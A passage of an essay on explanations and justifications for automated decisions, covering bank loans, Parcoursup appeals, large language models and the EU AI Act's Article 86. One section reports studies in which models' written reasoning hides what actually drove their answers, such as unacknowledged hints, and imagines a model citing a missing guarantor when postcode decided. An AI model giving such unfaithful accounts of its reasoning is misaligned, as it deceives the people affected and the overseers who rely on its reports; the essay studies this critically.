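The gender rule lacks a justification. Tajouri and colleagues define an explanation as an account of what actually happened in the process that led to a decision, and a justification as reasons for accepting the decision as legitimate. In their example, a bank explains refusing a loan by telling the applicant that her income is below the required threshold. She may understand this and still ask why the threshold is where it is. The bank begins to justify the decision when it answers that the threshold balances protecting borrowers from debts they cannot afford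 against giving more people access to credit.

A justification can be insincere, however. Tajouri and colleagues imagine a company that rejects job applicants who live outside a wealthy neighbourhood and says it wants to support the local economy, when the real effect is to keep out poorer or more ethnically diverse applicants. This example is a good argument for Dowek's order of priorities, because once the company has to state the rule about addresses, anyone can look up who lives in the neighbourhood and judge the justification.

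Parcoursup, the French university admissions system, shows that even a well-understood algorithm can leave people dissatisfied. It uses a standard matching method, but some universities select applicants by hand and others use their own local algorithms. According to Tajouri and colleagues, regional commissions receive about 23,000 appeals a year, and rejected applicants often get standardised replies. Describing the matching method to these applicants does not show them how a particular university selected its students, so they still lack an explanation in Dowek's sense. Many of them also believe that good students deserve a place on the course they choose, and no explanation can settle that disagreement about fairness.

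### Can large language models explain their decisions?

A large language model and the text of a loan application are an algorithm and an input, but the model is far too big for anyone to follow so, like the weather forecast, the pair fails as an explanation. Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer, and this text may be short and easy to read. If it is true, it would seem to be the explanation the customer needs.

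Researchers call stated reasoning faithful when it reflects the process that actually produced the answer. One way to test this is to add a hint to a question, such as a suggested answer, and check whether the answer changes and whether the reasoning mentions the hint. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) describes early work by Turpin and colleagues, who found that such hints could change a model's answers without changing its stated reasoning. Newer models still have this problem. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues, in which reasoning models acknowledged using a hint in only 1 to 20% of cases. It also cites *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), which tested twelve models with downloadable weights and found faithfulness between 39.7% and 89.9%, depending more on how a model was trained than on its size. The gap between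 the two studies may be partly due to method, since faithfulness scores depend on how researchers measure them (*Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, 2026).

These results do not quite answer the question for Dowek's definition, which does not require an explanation to follow the steps the computer took. In arithmetic, any sound proof is enough. A model might write that it refused a loan application for lack of a guarantor when the applicant's postcode made the difference. If the bank finds that other people without guarantors got loans, the rule that such applicants are refused is false, and the text explains nothing. But if the model does refuse everyone without a guarantor, the customer has a true rule she can use, even though the stated reasoning was unfaithful. She would still have good reason to feel deceived, which the definition does not capture.

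The studies show that a bank cannot copy out a model's reasoning and assume that the rule in it is true. A more promising approach is to have the model write a short program containing the lending rules and let that program make the decisions. People could then read and check the rules before any customer applied, and each refusal would come with an explanation in Dowek's sense. The bank might lose some accuracy, as in the example of the rain in Strasbourg.

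### The right to an explanation in EU law

European Union law gives people some right to an explanation. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) says that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles them to meaningful information about the logic of automated decisions. Article 86 of the AI Act extends to decisions that people make based on an AI system's output. The current text, on the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk page *Article 86*, entitles people to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The article covers most of the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026) counts credit scoring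 as high-risk. The Act has applied generally since 2 August 2026, and the amending law of July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), did not change Article 86. But it postponed the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk to 2 December 2027, so it is unclear whether anyone can rely on Article 86 before then. Systems already in use by that date may never have to comply unless their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint paper by digital rights groups, warns that this encourages companies to release systems before the deadline.

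Tajouri and colleagues point out that neither the GDPR nor the AI Act defines "explanation". A bank that listed low income and recent defaults as the main elements of its decision might satisfy Article 86 without giving the customer the rule that Dowek's definition would require. Article 86 does, however, require the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to provide the explanation. Here that is the bank. Dowek wrote only that an explanation must come with the decision, and did not specify whether the clerk, the bank or the programmer must provide it. His paper assigns no liability for a missing explanation or a wrongful refusal, and it does not discuss whether machines are autonomous.
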